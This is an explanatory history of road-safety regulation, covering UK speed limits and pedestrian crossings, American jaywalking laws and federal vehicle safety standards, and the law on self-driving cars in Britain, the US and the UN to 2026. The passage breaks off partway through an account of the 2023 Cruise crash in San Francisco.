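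More recent disputes have been about 20 mph limits. In September 2023 Wales made 20 mph the default on most streets that had a 30 mph limit. In the BBC's *How did the UK get the 30mph limit?*, the public health researcher Joanne-Marie Cairns credits 20 mph limits with reducing casualties by up to 25 per cent, but says they need other measures alongside them. An opponent quoted in the same article attributes the long fall in deaths to better roads, cars and brakes. Both can be right, since the fall from 7,985 deaths in 1966 to 1,633 in 2024 can have several causes.

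### Studs, beacons and stripes

Stanley's case for pedestrian crossings relied on figures from Paris. Between 1929 and 1932, as the authorities gradually installed crossings, the number of drivers in and around the city rose by 50 per cent while fatal accidents fell by 27 per cent. Fatal accidents per driver therefore fell by about half. But the figures only compared totals over time, without a similar city that had no crossings as a control.

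London's first crossings opened in the summer of 1934, before the Act passed, because the minister already had the power to set them up there. Police or traffic lights controlled the traffic at some crossings, and pedestrians had priority over vehicles at the rest. Stanley set no penalty for crossing elsewhere, but told the Commons that he would have "no hesitation" in making the system compulsory if it worked.

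Drivers could easily miss the metal studs that marked the edges of each crossing, so Hore-Belisha added orange globes on black and white posts, soon known as Belisha beacons. Hansard (1934) counts 499 accidents with injuries on London's crossings from 11 June to 1 December 1934, 213 of them at controlled crossings. Nobody knew how many people had used the crossings, so the count could not show whether they were safer than the rest of the street. Pedestrian deaths in London fell by 21.5 per cent in the first nine months of 1935 compared with the same months of 1934. The crossings may have helped, but so may the 30 mph limit, which covered most of London for six of those months.

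By the late 1940s, drivers and pedestrians were ignoring the crossings, according to The National Archives' *Pedestrian crossing*. In 1949 the Ministry of Transport tried painting stripes on the road. According to Guinness World Records' *First zebra crossing*, there were 1,000 experimental black and white crossings, and the ministry also tested blue with yellow and red with white.

The government's Road Research Laboratory reported on the trial in April 1950. An MP asked whether more pedestrians used striped crossings than plain ones, and the minister agreed that the report suggested they did (Hansard (1950)). Greater use does not by itself show that a crossing makes each pedestrian safer. The minister said he needed to consider other aspects before deciding. The stripes became law in October 1951, with the beacons kept on either side. The zebra crossing has changed little since.

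### Pandas and pelicans

A zebra crossing depends on drivers stopping whenever somebody steps onto it. On a busy road they may not stop, and a steady stream of pedestrians can hold up traffic for a long time. In February 1962 Ernest Marples, the Minister of Transport, had two new reports from the laboratory. One compared accident rates on zebras with those within 50 yards of them, and the other measured the risks of crossing seven roads in West London. One of the reports suggested trying lights in place of some zebras. Marples told the Commons that he would first see how his own push-button crossings worked (Hansard (1962)).

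These were the panda crossings, which opened that April, the first of them outside Waterloo station in London. They had triangles on the road instead of stripes, and the signals had no green light. Pelican crossings, whose name comes from "pedestrian light controlled", began to replace them in 1969 and had signals much closer to those at an ordinary junction.

| What drivers should do | Panda, 1962 | Pelican, 1969 |
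|---|---|---|
| Go | No light | Steady green |
| Stop if it is safe to do so | Pulsating amber | Steady amber |
| Stop | Pulsating red | Steady red |
| Go if nobody is crossing | Flashing amber | Flashing amber |

At a panda crossing, drivers had to tell a pulsating amber light, which meant stop, from a flashing one, which meant they could go if the crossing was clear. An unlit signal meant they could drive on, but a broken signal looked the same. The experiment tested whether people could follow the sequence, and too many could not. The pelican crossing kept only the flashing amber, and drivers already knew its other three lights.

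Pedestrians also had to learn how light-controlled crossings worked. Some expected the signal to change as soon as they pressed the button, like a light at home. When a reporter in Swansea, quoted in *Pedestrian Crossings*, pressed the button at one of the town's new crossings, the traffic carried on for several seconds.

Researchers found it hard to establish whether pelican crossings were safer than zebra crossings. Early comparisons of accidents were often inconclusive, or held only for one town or a short time. Councils also tended to put pelicans, which have traffic lights, on their busiest roads, so a pelican could have more accidents than a zebra on a quiet street and still be the better choice for its site.

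### Jaywalking in American cities

By 1935 some people in Britain wanted to put more of the duty to prevent accidents on pedestrians. Commercial Motor's *An Informative Accident Analysis* reported that the ministry had analysed 1,500 fatal accidents from early that year and attributed 736 mainly to pedestrians and 376 to drivers. In 1936 an MP asked for penalties to regulate pedestrians in the same way as vehicles (Hansard, 1936). Parliament never created a general offence of crossing in the wrong place, but many American cities did.

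The historian Peter Norton describes how this happened in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). At the start of the 1920s, Americans still widely thought of the street as a place where anybody could walk and children could play. Newspapers blamed drivers for traffic deaths, and cities held parades in memory of the children killed. In Cincinnati, more than 42,000 people signed a petition for a local law requiring owners to fit their cars with a device that limited them to 25 mph. Car dealers campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it in November 1923.

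Norton argues that the threat of such laws united motor clubs, dealers and manufacturers behind a different explanation of accidents, which blamed careless pedestrians. "Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to behave in a city. Motor clubs spread the term through safety campaigns and in schools, and a manufacturers' association supplied newspapers with accident reports that tended to blame the pedestrian. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that restricted where pedestrians could cross. The code became a basis for the 1928 model city ordinance that came out of Herbert Hoover's street safety conferences.

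Other historians have given more weight to what the public wanted. Scott Bottles, in *Los Angeles and the Automobile* (1987), argues that people in the city turned to cars because they were fed up with the streetcar companies. If so, many voters would have wanted clear roads without persuasion from the motor trade. Kansas City's 1912 rule against jaywalking also complicates Norton's account a little, because it came years before the campaigns of the 1920s. Police and safety councils had their own reasons for wanting orderly crossings. Norton's evidence is strongest on how the industry organised itself and what it set out to achieve. It is harder to know how different the laws would have been without the industry's efforts.

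Britain also had a well-connected motoring lobby and officials who blamed pedestrians for about half of fatal accidents. Stanley was willing to make use of the crossings compulsory. In the 1960s London experimented on three busy shopping streets, using a model that *Pedestrian Crossings* says came from New York's treatment of jaywalkers, but the experiment did not lead to a national rule. A motoring lobby was evidently not enough by itself to change the law.

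Some American places have since relaxed their jaywalking laws. In 2023 California barred police from ticketing pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk unless there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024.

### Does paint protect pedestrians?

If the law sends people to marked crossings, it matters whether they are safer there. The largest American study of this is *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations*, by Charles Zegeer and colleagues for the Federal Highway Administration, published in its final form in 2005. It covered 1,000 marked crossings in 30 cities, none with a traffic signal or stop sign, and 1,000 unmarked ones nearby. In most states a junction legally has a crossing even if none is painted, so drivers generally have to give way at both kinds.

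The researchers collected about five years of crash records for each site and allowed for the number of pedestrians and vehicles. The results depended on the road:

- On two-lane roads, marked and unmarked crossings had about the same rate of pedestrian crashes.
- On roads with more lanes and over about 12,000 vehicles a day, crossings with markings and nothing else had a higher rate than unmarked ones.
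- On multi-lane roads, a raised island in the middle went with a lower rate whether or not the crossing had markings.

One kind of crash explains part of the difference. A driver in the near lane stops for a pedestrian, which drivers are more likely to do at a marked crossing, and the stopped car hides the pedestrian from a driver coming up in the next lane. Such crashes made up 33 of the 188 pedestrian crashes at marked crossings and none of the 41 at unmarked ones.

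Cities did not choose the crossings at random and may have painted the more dangerous ones first. Matching each site with one nearby reduces that problem but can't remove it. The researchers recommended adding islands, better lighting or signals on busy roads, rather than removing the paint.

Zebra crossings in Britain have beacons, first used in 1934, as well as painted stripes. Since 1971 they have also had zigzag lines on the approach, where drivers may not park or overtake the vehicle nearest the crossing. The overtaking ban addresses the kind of crash that the American researchers found.

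The latest British trials, by contrast, use less equipment. A full zebra with beacons and zigzags is expensive for a quiet side street, so Greater Manchester tried stripes alone. Huseyin (2021) reports in *Zebras on side roads 'change driver behaviour'* that the proportion of drivers who gave way to pedestrians rose from about four in ten to seven in ten. Wales commissioned a similar trial in Cardiff. TRL's *Side road zebra crossing trial report* (2023) covers how often drivers gave way, their speed, how close they came to people crossing and how long those people waited, along with a workshop for disabled people. These trials measured behaviour because a few side streets have too few crashes to compare. The American finding on two-lane roads is a reason to be careful about assuming that seven drivers in ten giving way will mean fewer injuries, especially if pedestrians come to expect every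 driver to give way.

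## Safety standards for the car itself: the United States from 1966

Speed limits and crossings are meant to prevent collisions, while seat belts and stronger doors protect people in a collision. Until the 1960s, American law required very little protection of this kind. Officials tried to improve roads and driving, and left car design to manufacturers.

### Blaming the driver

Safety campaigners called the careless motorist "the nut behind the wheel". *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how the car industry supported better roads and driver training for decades while making its cars bigger, faster and more powerful. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, and when the model sold badly, the industry stopped using safety to sell cars.

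Drivers cause most crashes, but that doesn't explain why the people inside get hurt. The engineer Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in 1917, studied people who had fallen from great heights and lived. He concluded in 1942 that the body can withstand a very large force spread over enough distance and area. To stop from a speed *v* within a distance *d*, a body must decelerate at an average of *v*²/2*d*. At 30 mph (44 feet per second), a belted driver who stops over 2 feet as the front of the car crumples undergoes about 15 g, or 15 times the force of gravity. An unbelted driver who keeps moving until he hits the dashboard, and stops within 2 inches, undergoes about 180 g.

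Automotive Crash Injury Research, a project at Cornell University, applied this approach to real car crashes and found that people thrown out of the car were especially likely to die. Frazier (2023) notes in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* that manufacturers soon fitted safer door latches, though no law required them to. Insurers founded a research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in 1959. But road deaths kept rising with traffic, and the National Safety Council estimated that there were 49,000 in 1965 (quoted by the University of Delaware).

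### Nader, General Motors and the Senate

Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that manufacturers put style and cost before safety, and that campaigns aimed at drivers were a cheap alternative to building safer cars. His best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM). He said its rear end could break away in a turn and roll the car over. Federal tests reported in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. Nader's broader argument didn't depend on the Corvair, because he wanted cars to protect people in a crash, whatever caused it. He told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that even drunk or distracted drivers, and the people they hit, should have "a second line of defense".

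GM had already hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about his politics and why he was unmarried. The day after he testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building and a guard became suspicious. GM admitted the investigation in March, and its president, James Roche, apologised at a televised hearing on the 22nd. Nader sued, and GM paid him $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing.

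The scandal probably did more to strengthen the law than to bring it about. Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee had been investigating traffic safety since March 1965, and President Johnson sent Congress a proposal a week before GM's admission. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), the final Act was much more rigorous than the administration's proposal, and it passed the Senate by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 365 to 0. Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

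### Standards, self-certification and type approval

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the federal government to set minimum safety standards for every new vehicle. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". The agency in charge has been called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970. Its first director, William Haddon, was a doctor who approached crash injuries as a public health problem.

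Congress wanted the first standards by January 1967 and told the agency to base them on existing ones, so they mostly made current good practice compulsory. Later ones were supposed to be performance standards that would push manufacturers to invent. The crash test in Standard 208, which covers the protection of occupants, shows how such a rule works. In the version of the late 1980s, a car hit a fixed barrier at 30 mph with instrumented dummies in the front seats. The dummy's head injury score could not exceed 1,000:

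score = *T* × *A*^2.5

*A* is the head's average deceleration in g over a period of *T* seconds, and engineers use the period of up to 0.036 seconds that gives the highest score. A steady 60 g for 0.036 seconds scores 1,004 and fails, while 50 g scores 636 and passes. The power of 2.5 makes a short, violent blow count for much more than a long, gentle one. Manufacturers may use belts, airbags, padding or a softer front end to get below 1,000.

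In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets every safety standard, and the government does not approve it before it goes on sale. NHTSA buys some models from dealers and tests them. If a car fails, or has a defect that affects safety, the manufacturer must recall it and, since 1974, pay for the repair.

European countries use *type approval*, in which a public authority must approve a sample of each new model before the maker can sell it. Authorities also check that the factory keeps building what they approved. Approval in one European Union member state is valid in all the others, so a maker can choose which authority to apply to, which gives authorities some reason to be lenient. Volkswagen's diesel cars had European approval although their software was designed to detect and cheat emissions tests. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars and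 fine makers itself. Type approval can stop a dangerous model before anyone buys one, while self-certification gets new designs to buyers sooner but depends on later checks and on penalties large enough to worry the maker.

### The dispute over airbags and automatic belts

From 1968 new American cars had to have seat belts, but most people didn't wear them. The government therefore turned to *passive restraints*, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. These included airbags, which inflate when sensors detect a crash, and automatic belts, which are attached to the door and wrap around the occupant when it closes.

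Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counts about 60 official notices on the subject. These were the main decisions:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| **1969** | The Department of Transportation proposes passive restraints. |
| **1972** | It requires them in the front seats of cars built after August 1975. Until then makers may fit belts with an *ignition interlock*, which stops the car from starting unless people buckle up. |
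| **1974** | Congress forbids the department to require or accept interlocks. |
| **1976** | Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement, after a year's delay. |
| **1977** | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it, starting with large cars of model year 1982. |
| **1981** | Under President Reagan, NHTSA delays it and then rescinds it. |
| **1983** | The Supreme Court finds the rescission unlawful. |
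| **1984** | Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new requirement, phased in over four years from September 1986. |
| **1991** | Congress requires airbags, in all new cars by model year 1998. |

The interlock did the most political damage. Lee Iacocca of Ford had promoted it, although he called shoulder harnesses and head rests "complete wastes of money" in a taped meeting with President Nixon, quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. In 1972 a court accepted passive restraints in principle but found the test dummy too loosely specified to be "objective". The ruling left the interlock option in place, and makers fitted interlocks to most 1974 model-year cars. Drivers found that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the engine from starting. Supporters thought interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command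 and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Congress banned them anyway, along with any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future passive restraint rules.

Coleman thought that passive restraints were feasible and affordable but feared another revolt, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to get the public used to the restraints. Adams thought a trial unnecessary. When Adams's rule reached the appeal court in 1979, some challengers wanted it struck down and others wanted it strengthened. The court upheld the rule in *Pacific Legal Foundation et al*.

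By 1981 car sales were poor, and makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars. The department had expected 60 per cent to have airbags. Most of the automatic belts were easy to detach and leave off. NHTSA said it could no longer be confident that the rule would raise belt use by even 5 percentage points, and thought this too little benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

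State Farm, a large car insurer, sued. White's opinion for the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may change its mind, but required it to give reasons that fit the evidence. The justices found the reasoning faulty on three points:

- *Airbags.* If detachable belts were useless, NHTSA could have required airbags, which it still considered effective. It had not discussed this at all.
- *Belts that don't detach.* NHTSA had treated these like the interlock, although they don't stop a car from starting.
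- *Habit.* Once somebody reconnects an automatic belt, it goes on working until somebody disconnects it again. NHTSA had not considered that occasional belt wearers might therefore become regular ones.

All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but four thought NHTSA's explanation about detachable belts was good enough. The Court sent the question back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install anything. Dole issued her rule in 1984, "after nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking, and litigation", as the Justice Department put it.

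Dole added the unusual condition that the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Car makers, who had spent years fighting passive restraints, now paid for campaigns to make their customers wear seat belts. Many states passed laws, but too few met the federal criteria, so the requirement stayed.

### Why a known device took two decades

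Changes of government explain much of the delay. The rule needed several years' notice so manufacturers could redesign their cars, and both Coleman and Reagan's officials withdrew it before it took effect. The courts added to the delay by wanting evidence from real traffic that a device was practical, when few cars would have the device until a rule required it. GM sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s.

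Carmakers had strong reasons to resist, since they would pay for the design work and be blamed for any failure. Many customers also disliked being told to wear seat belts, so the makers had public opinion on their side. NHTSA estimated in 1980 that passive restraints would save 9,000 lives a year once every car had them, which gives some idea of how many deaths earlier adoption could have prevented.

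But some of the caution was justified. Early airbags had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash, so they inflated with great force. By 2008 they had killed about 290 people, most of them children, in minor crashes. In 1997 NHTSA allowed carmakers to use a gentler test, and they made the bags less powerful. Even under a performance standard, the choice of dummy influences whom the design protects. Coleman's trial might have revealed the problem while few cars had airbags, but most cars would have gone without them for several more years.

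### Making people wear belts

Requiring people to wear seat belts costs much less than fitting airbags. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* names the Australian state of Victoria as the first jurisdiction to require seat belt use, in 1970. The law took effect that December. Road deaths in Victoria fell by 13 per cent, from 1,061 in 1970 to 923 in 1971. In the rest of Australia they fell by under 3 per cent, from 2,737 to 2,667, although New South Wales brought in its own law before the end of 1971.

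The difference of about 10 percentage points is good evidence that the law worked, especially because the totals include pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom belts can't protect. But 1970 was a very bad year in Victoria, so deaths might have fallen somewhat anyway. They did stay low in 1972, at 915.

New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1984. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) finds only one abrupt improvement in the safety of the average car on American roads, between 1984 and 1988, when state laws prompted millions of people to use belts their cars already had.

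### Counting the lives saved

Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 American lives from 1960 to 2012. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* attributes more than 330,000 of these to seat belts. The method combines separate studies of each device. Kahane gives the example of 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology:

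1. Steering columns that absorb energy reduce deaths by 12.1 per cent, leaving 879.
2. Lap and shoulder belts, if everyone wears them, reduce the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, leaving 510.
3. Airbags reduce those by 25.3 per cent, leaving 381.

The model does this calculation in reverse, starting with the deaths that occurred and working out how many more there would have been without the equipment.

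Deaths of car and light truck occupants per mile fell by 81 per cent from 1960 to 2012. Kahane attributes a 56 per cent reduction in risk to the vehicles and belt use, and a 57 per cent reduction to everything else, including better roads, medicine and changes in who was driving. Together, these reductions leave 0.44 × 0.43, or 19 per cent, of the 1960 risk.

In *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA more recently estimated that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. Mashaw and Harfst had already objected to giving the standards so much credit. They point out that all 18 of the life-saving car technologies behind an earlier federal estimate were on sale before the standards required them, and that 14 were already in at least half of new cars. Some carmakers would surely have kept adding them without the standards.

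Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, partly answer this objection by separating what carmakers did voluntarily from what the rules added. They put the total cost at about $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, and attribute 63 per cent of the benefits to the rules. The split is uncertain because nobody can observe what carmakers would have done without regulation. Even if the rules produced only a tenth of the benefits, that tenth would exceed the entire cost.

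Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an estimated 36,640 road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles traveled, the second-lowest rate on record. About a quarter fewer people died than in 1965, even though there was several times as much traffic.

### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards had saved no lives on balance. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the new equipment. But a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or pay less attention. If crashes rose by 20 per cent as a result, the benefit would disappear. Pedestrians would be worse off, because they would face the extra crashes without the protection.

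Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to model how road deaths depended on factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then projected the model to 1972 and compared its predictions with the actual deaths. Total deaths were about as high as the model predicted they would be without regulation. Fewer car occupants died than predicted, but more people outside cars did, which fitted his theory.

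Leon Robertson, who studied injuries for the IIHS, replied in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists with pedestrians. Motorcycling was growing rapidly, so those deaths would have risen whatever car drivers did. Forecasts of this kind are also unreliable, because a small error in estimating the trend before 1966 makes the forecast more wrong each year. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some evidence that drivers took more risks, but the effect was far too small to cancel the benefit of the equipment.

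Belt laws provide a better test because they change behaviour quickly in the same cars. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin (1986) found that after Britain's 1983 law, deaths and serious injuries fell by about 23 per cent among drivers and 30 per cent among front-seat passengers. Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists rose somewhat, as Peltzman would expect, but their deaths and serious injuries combined showed no clear increase. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states as their laws came in and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than NHTSA assumed. They found no significant evidence of more careless driving.

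Drivers probably react to some safety features, especially ones they can feel, such as better brakes. They are less likely to react to a steering column that collapses in a crash, because most don't know it is there. Peltzman was right that engineers should not assume behaviour stays the same, but later evidence is strongly against his claim that drivers' reactions cancel out the benefit.

### From standards to recalls

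Congress expected NHTSA to work mainly through standards. Recalls were almost an afterthought, since defects cause few crashes. In a federal survey published in 2008, the vehicle's condition explained only 130 of 5,471 crashes, and some of those vehicles were old or badly maintained rather than defective.

Mashaw and Harfst, both lawyers, argue that the American legal system reversed these priorities. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its standards between 1968 and 1978, but it won several important cases about recalls. Judges let the agency treat a part as defective if it failed often enough, even without proof that anyone had been hurt. In the same 1974 Act, Congress banned the interlock and strengthened the agency's recall power. White House economists began to demand cost-benefit analyses of standards, but not of recalls. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million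 in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80. By NHTSA's account, no major new standard took effect for cars between 1974 and 1986.

NHTSA returned to making rules around 2000, but by then it mostly required what makers were already installing. After parents campaigned about children killed by reversing cars, Congress ordered a standard for rear visibility by 2011, but NHTSA did not issue it until 2014. The share of cars available with a rear camera rose from about 5 per cent in 2005 to 85 per cent by 2014. By waiting, NHTSA avoided a fight with the industry but lost much of the benefit of having a rule.

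The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed the theory before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said that NHTSA had kept issuing many rules, that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court, and that lawsuits had challenged only about 2 per cent of its rules. He agreed that the number of final rule documents had fallen, from an average of 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst answer that a count treats a minor amendment like a major new standard, and that makers have no reason to sue over a rule that requires nothing new. Their argument is stronger on what the rules achieved. It is harder to prove that the courts were the main cause, because Reagan's election, the cost-benefit reviews and the anger over the interlock also pushed NHTSA away from making new rules.

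Nobody has properly measured what recalls achieve. McDonald (2009), a Volkswagen lawyer, complained that NHTSA knew far more about the cost of its standards than about the cost of its recalls. One econometric study estimates that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10 per cent, but the estimate applies only to models with a defect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective*, written after complaints that Toyotas accelerated by themselves, objects that recalls usually come only after people have been hurt. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022), by contrast, presents the American system as flexible enough to protect people as technology changes.

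Some safety improvements now come from ratings rather than standards. NHTSA began publishing crash test results for consumers in the late 1970s, and the IIHS started its own programme in 1995 to encourage improvements beyond the federal minimum. Ratings work only if buyers care about safety, and Ford's experience in 1956 had seemed to show that they didn't.

Automatic emergency braking is a later test of Mashaw and Harfst's account. In 2016 twenty makers promised to fit it to nearly all their cars by 2022, and they largely did. In 2024 NHTSA went further, issuing a standard that would require cars to stop by themselves and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. The makers' association said this was not practicable with available technology and sued in January 2025.

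## Self-driving cars under transport law, to December 2026

An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Emergency braking and similar aids leave a person in charge. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and Chinese companies do the same in China.

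For more than a century, road law had placed duties on the person in the driver's seat. Authorities tested and licensed drivers, and courts asked whether a driver had taken reasonable care. When the seat is empty, the police have nobody to fine. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and let it go without a ticket because the form had no box for a driverless car.

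A software update can change overnight how thousands of cars drive, so it can spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles by updating their software, because some had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, continued to report violations. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that federal investigators opened an inquiry into the problem in January 2026.

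### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* before the country had any driverless service to regulate. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The government must publish safety principles for judging this, designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall.

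The Act divides up what used to be the driver's responsibilities:

- *The company.* Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and financial standing. It has to make sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test, including after an update. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must also deal with problems during the journey.
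- *Traffic offences.* A vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence with a person in control. Some offences depend on what the driver knew or intended, so the Act assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. An infraction is a ground for suspending or withdrawing the authorisation.
- *The person inside.* Someone who sits at the controls while the system drives is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity normally ends if the car demands that they take over and they fail to do so in time. They remain liable for unpaid tolls.
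- *Investigation.* Government inspectors can enter premises, seize records and question witnesses to find out what caused an incident. Their job is to reduce risk, and they may not give an opinion on blame.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles, which include obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to the emergency services. The agency that runs the driving test has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' criteria to software. The Dutch authority is considering holding automated lane keeping to a higher standard, that of a driver who could enter training as an examiner.

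A driving test works reasonably well for people because someone who can handle one busy junction can usually handle the next. But software may drive a test route perfectly and then fail in a situation no examiner thought of. The Act therefore also requires the government to monitor the vehicles in use and report on them every year.

"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low for a machine. Manufacturers objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The UK government sided with the manufacturers. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because it expected early trials in Britain to be too small to show whether a vehicle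 had met one.

### Permits and the first rides in London

Most of the Act is not yet in force. The law firm CMS expects the full system, including vehicle authorisation, to be in place in the second half of 2027. The part on passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 and lets the government grant permits for pilot services, with or without a safety driver.

A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL. The law treats the authority as having consented unless it refuses in writing, with reasons, within six weeks. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should grant the permits itself, as it does for taxis. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets.

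Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 without using the new permits. TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible even while the software drives. By then, no operator had finished even the first stage of the permit process in London.

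Transport for London's approval of a supervised robocab service covers up to 15 cars for a year, according to London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The cars still had drivers on 1 November, when EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the mayor was asking for more powers over robocab services. In a survey of 1,053 Londoners that June, 42 per cent opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 per cent supported them.

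### American reports, exemptions and permits

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. An automated driving system doesn't fit this division because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. In 2016 the federal regulator, NHTSA, told Google that it would treat such a system as the "driver" when interpreting some of its standards. But those standards were written for human drivers, and they don't test how well software drives.

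American makers certify their own cars, so a company that adds an automated system to an ordinary car needs no federal approval. Waymo did this with the Jaguar I-Pace. A car built without a steering wheel or mirrors may need an exemption from the standards, and NHTSA can exempt only 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit to as many as 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. A new bill, which a House committee took up in early 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require makers to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence.

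NHTSA has relied instead on recalls and mandatory crash reporting. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the driving system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and since 2025 they have had five. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. The public version leaves out the street and the exact date, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

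California goes further and requires permission in advance. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and general deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV publishes collision reports, which the companies write themselves, even for minor incidents. According to one report, a cyclist in San Francisco in July 2024 touched a stationary Waymo, backed up, dropped the bicycle and fell over. Since July 2026 the police in California have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which the officers in San Bruno could not do.

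Independent investigators can gather evidence beyond the company's account. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, reports that the child had minor injuries and that a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. The NTSB is investigating the probable cause so it can recommend improvements, and NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into a possible defect.

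### The United Nations rules

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats this requirement as met if the vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the technical and traffic rules of the country where it is used. Each country can therefore allow driverless cars on its own roads without obliging its neighbours to admit them.

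The first UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020, covered only keeping in lane on motorways, at up to 60 km/h. It now allows up to 130 km/h. A much broader regulation would cover automated driving in general. By the account of the UK government, it would require three things beyond the car's own performance:

1. a safety management system in the company, with monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use;
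2. an evaluation of the company's test methods, whether in simulation, on a track or on the road;
3. a safety case.

In June 2026 the government expected the regulation, if adopted, to take effect in early 2027. Its standard, a "competent and careful human driver", is nearly the same as Britain's. Approval authorities would have to judge how a company works as well as inspect a sample car, because the software they approve will soon change.

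### Cruise in San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, one of its cars seriously injured a pedestrian:

1. At about 9.30 p.m. a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The driver fled.
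2. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped.
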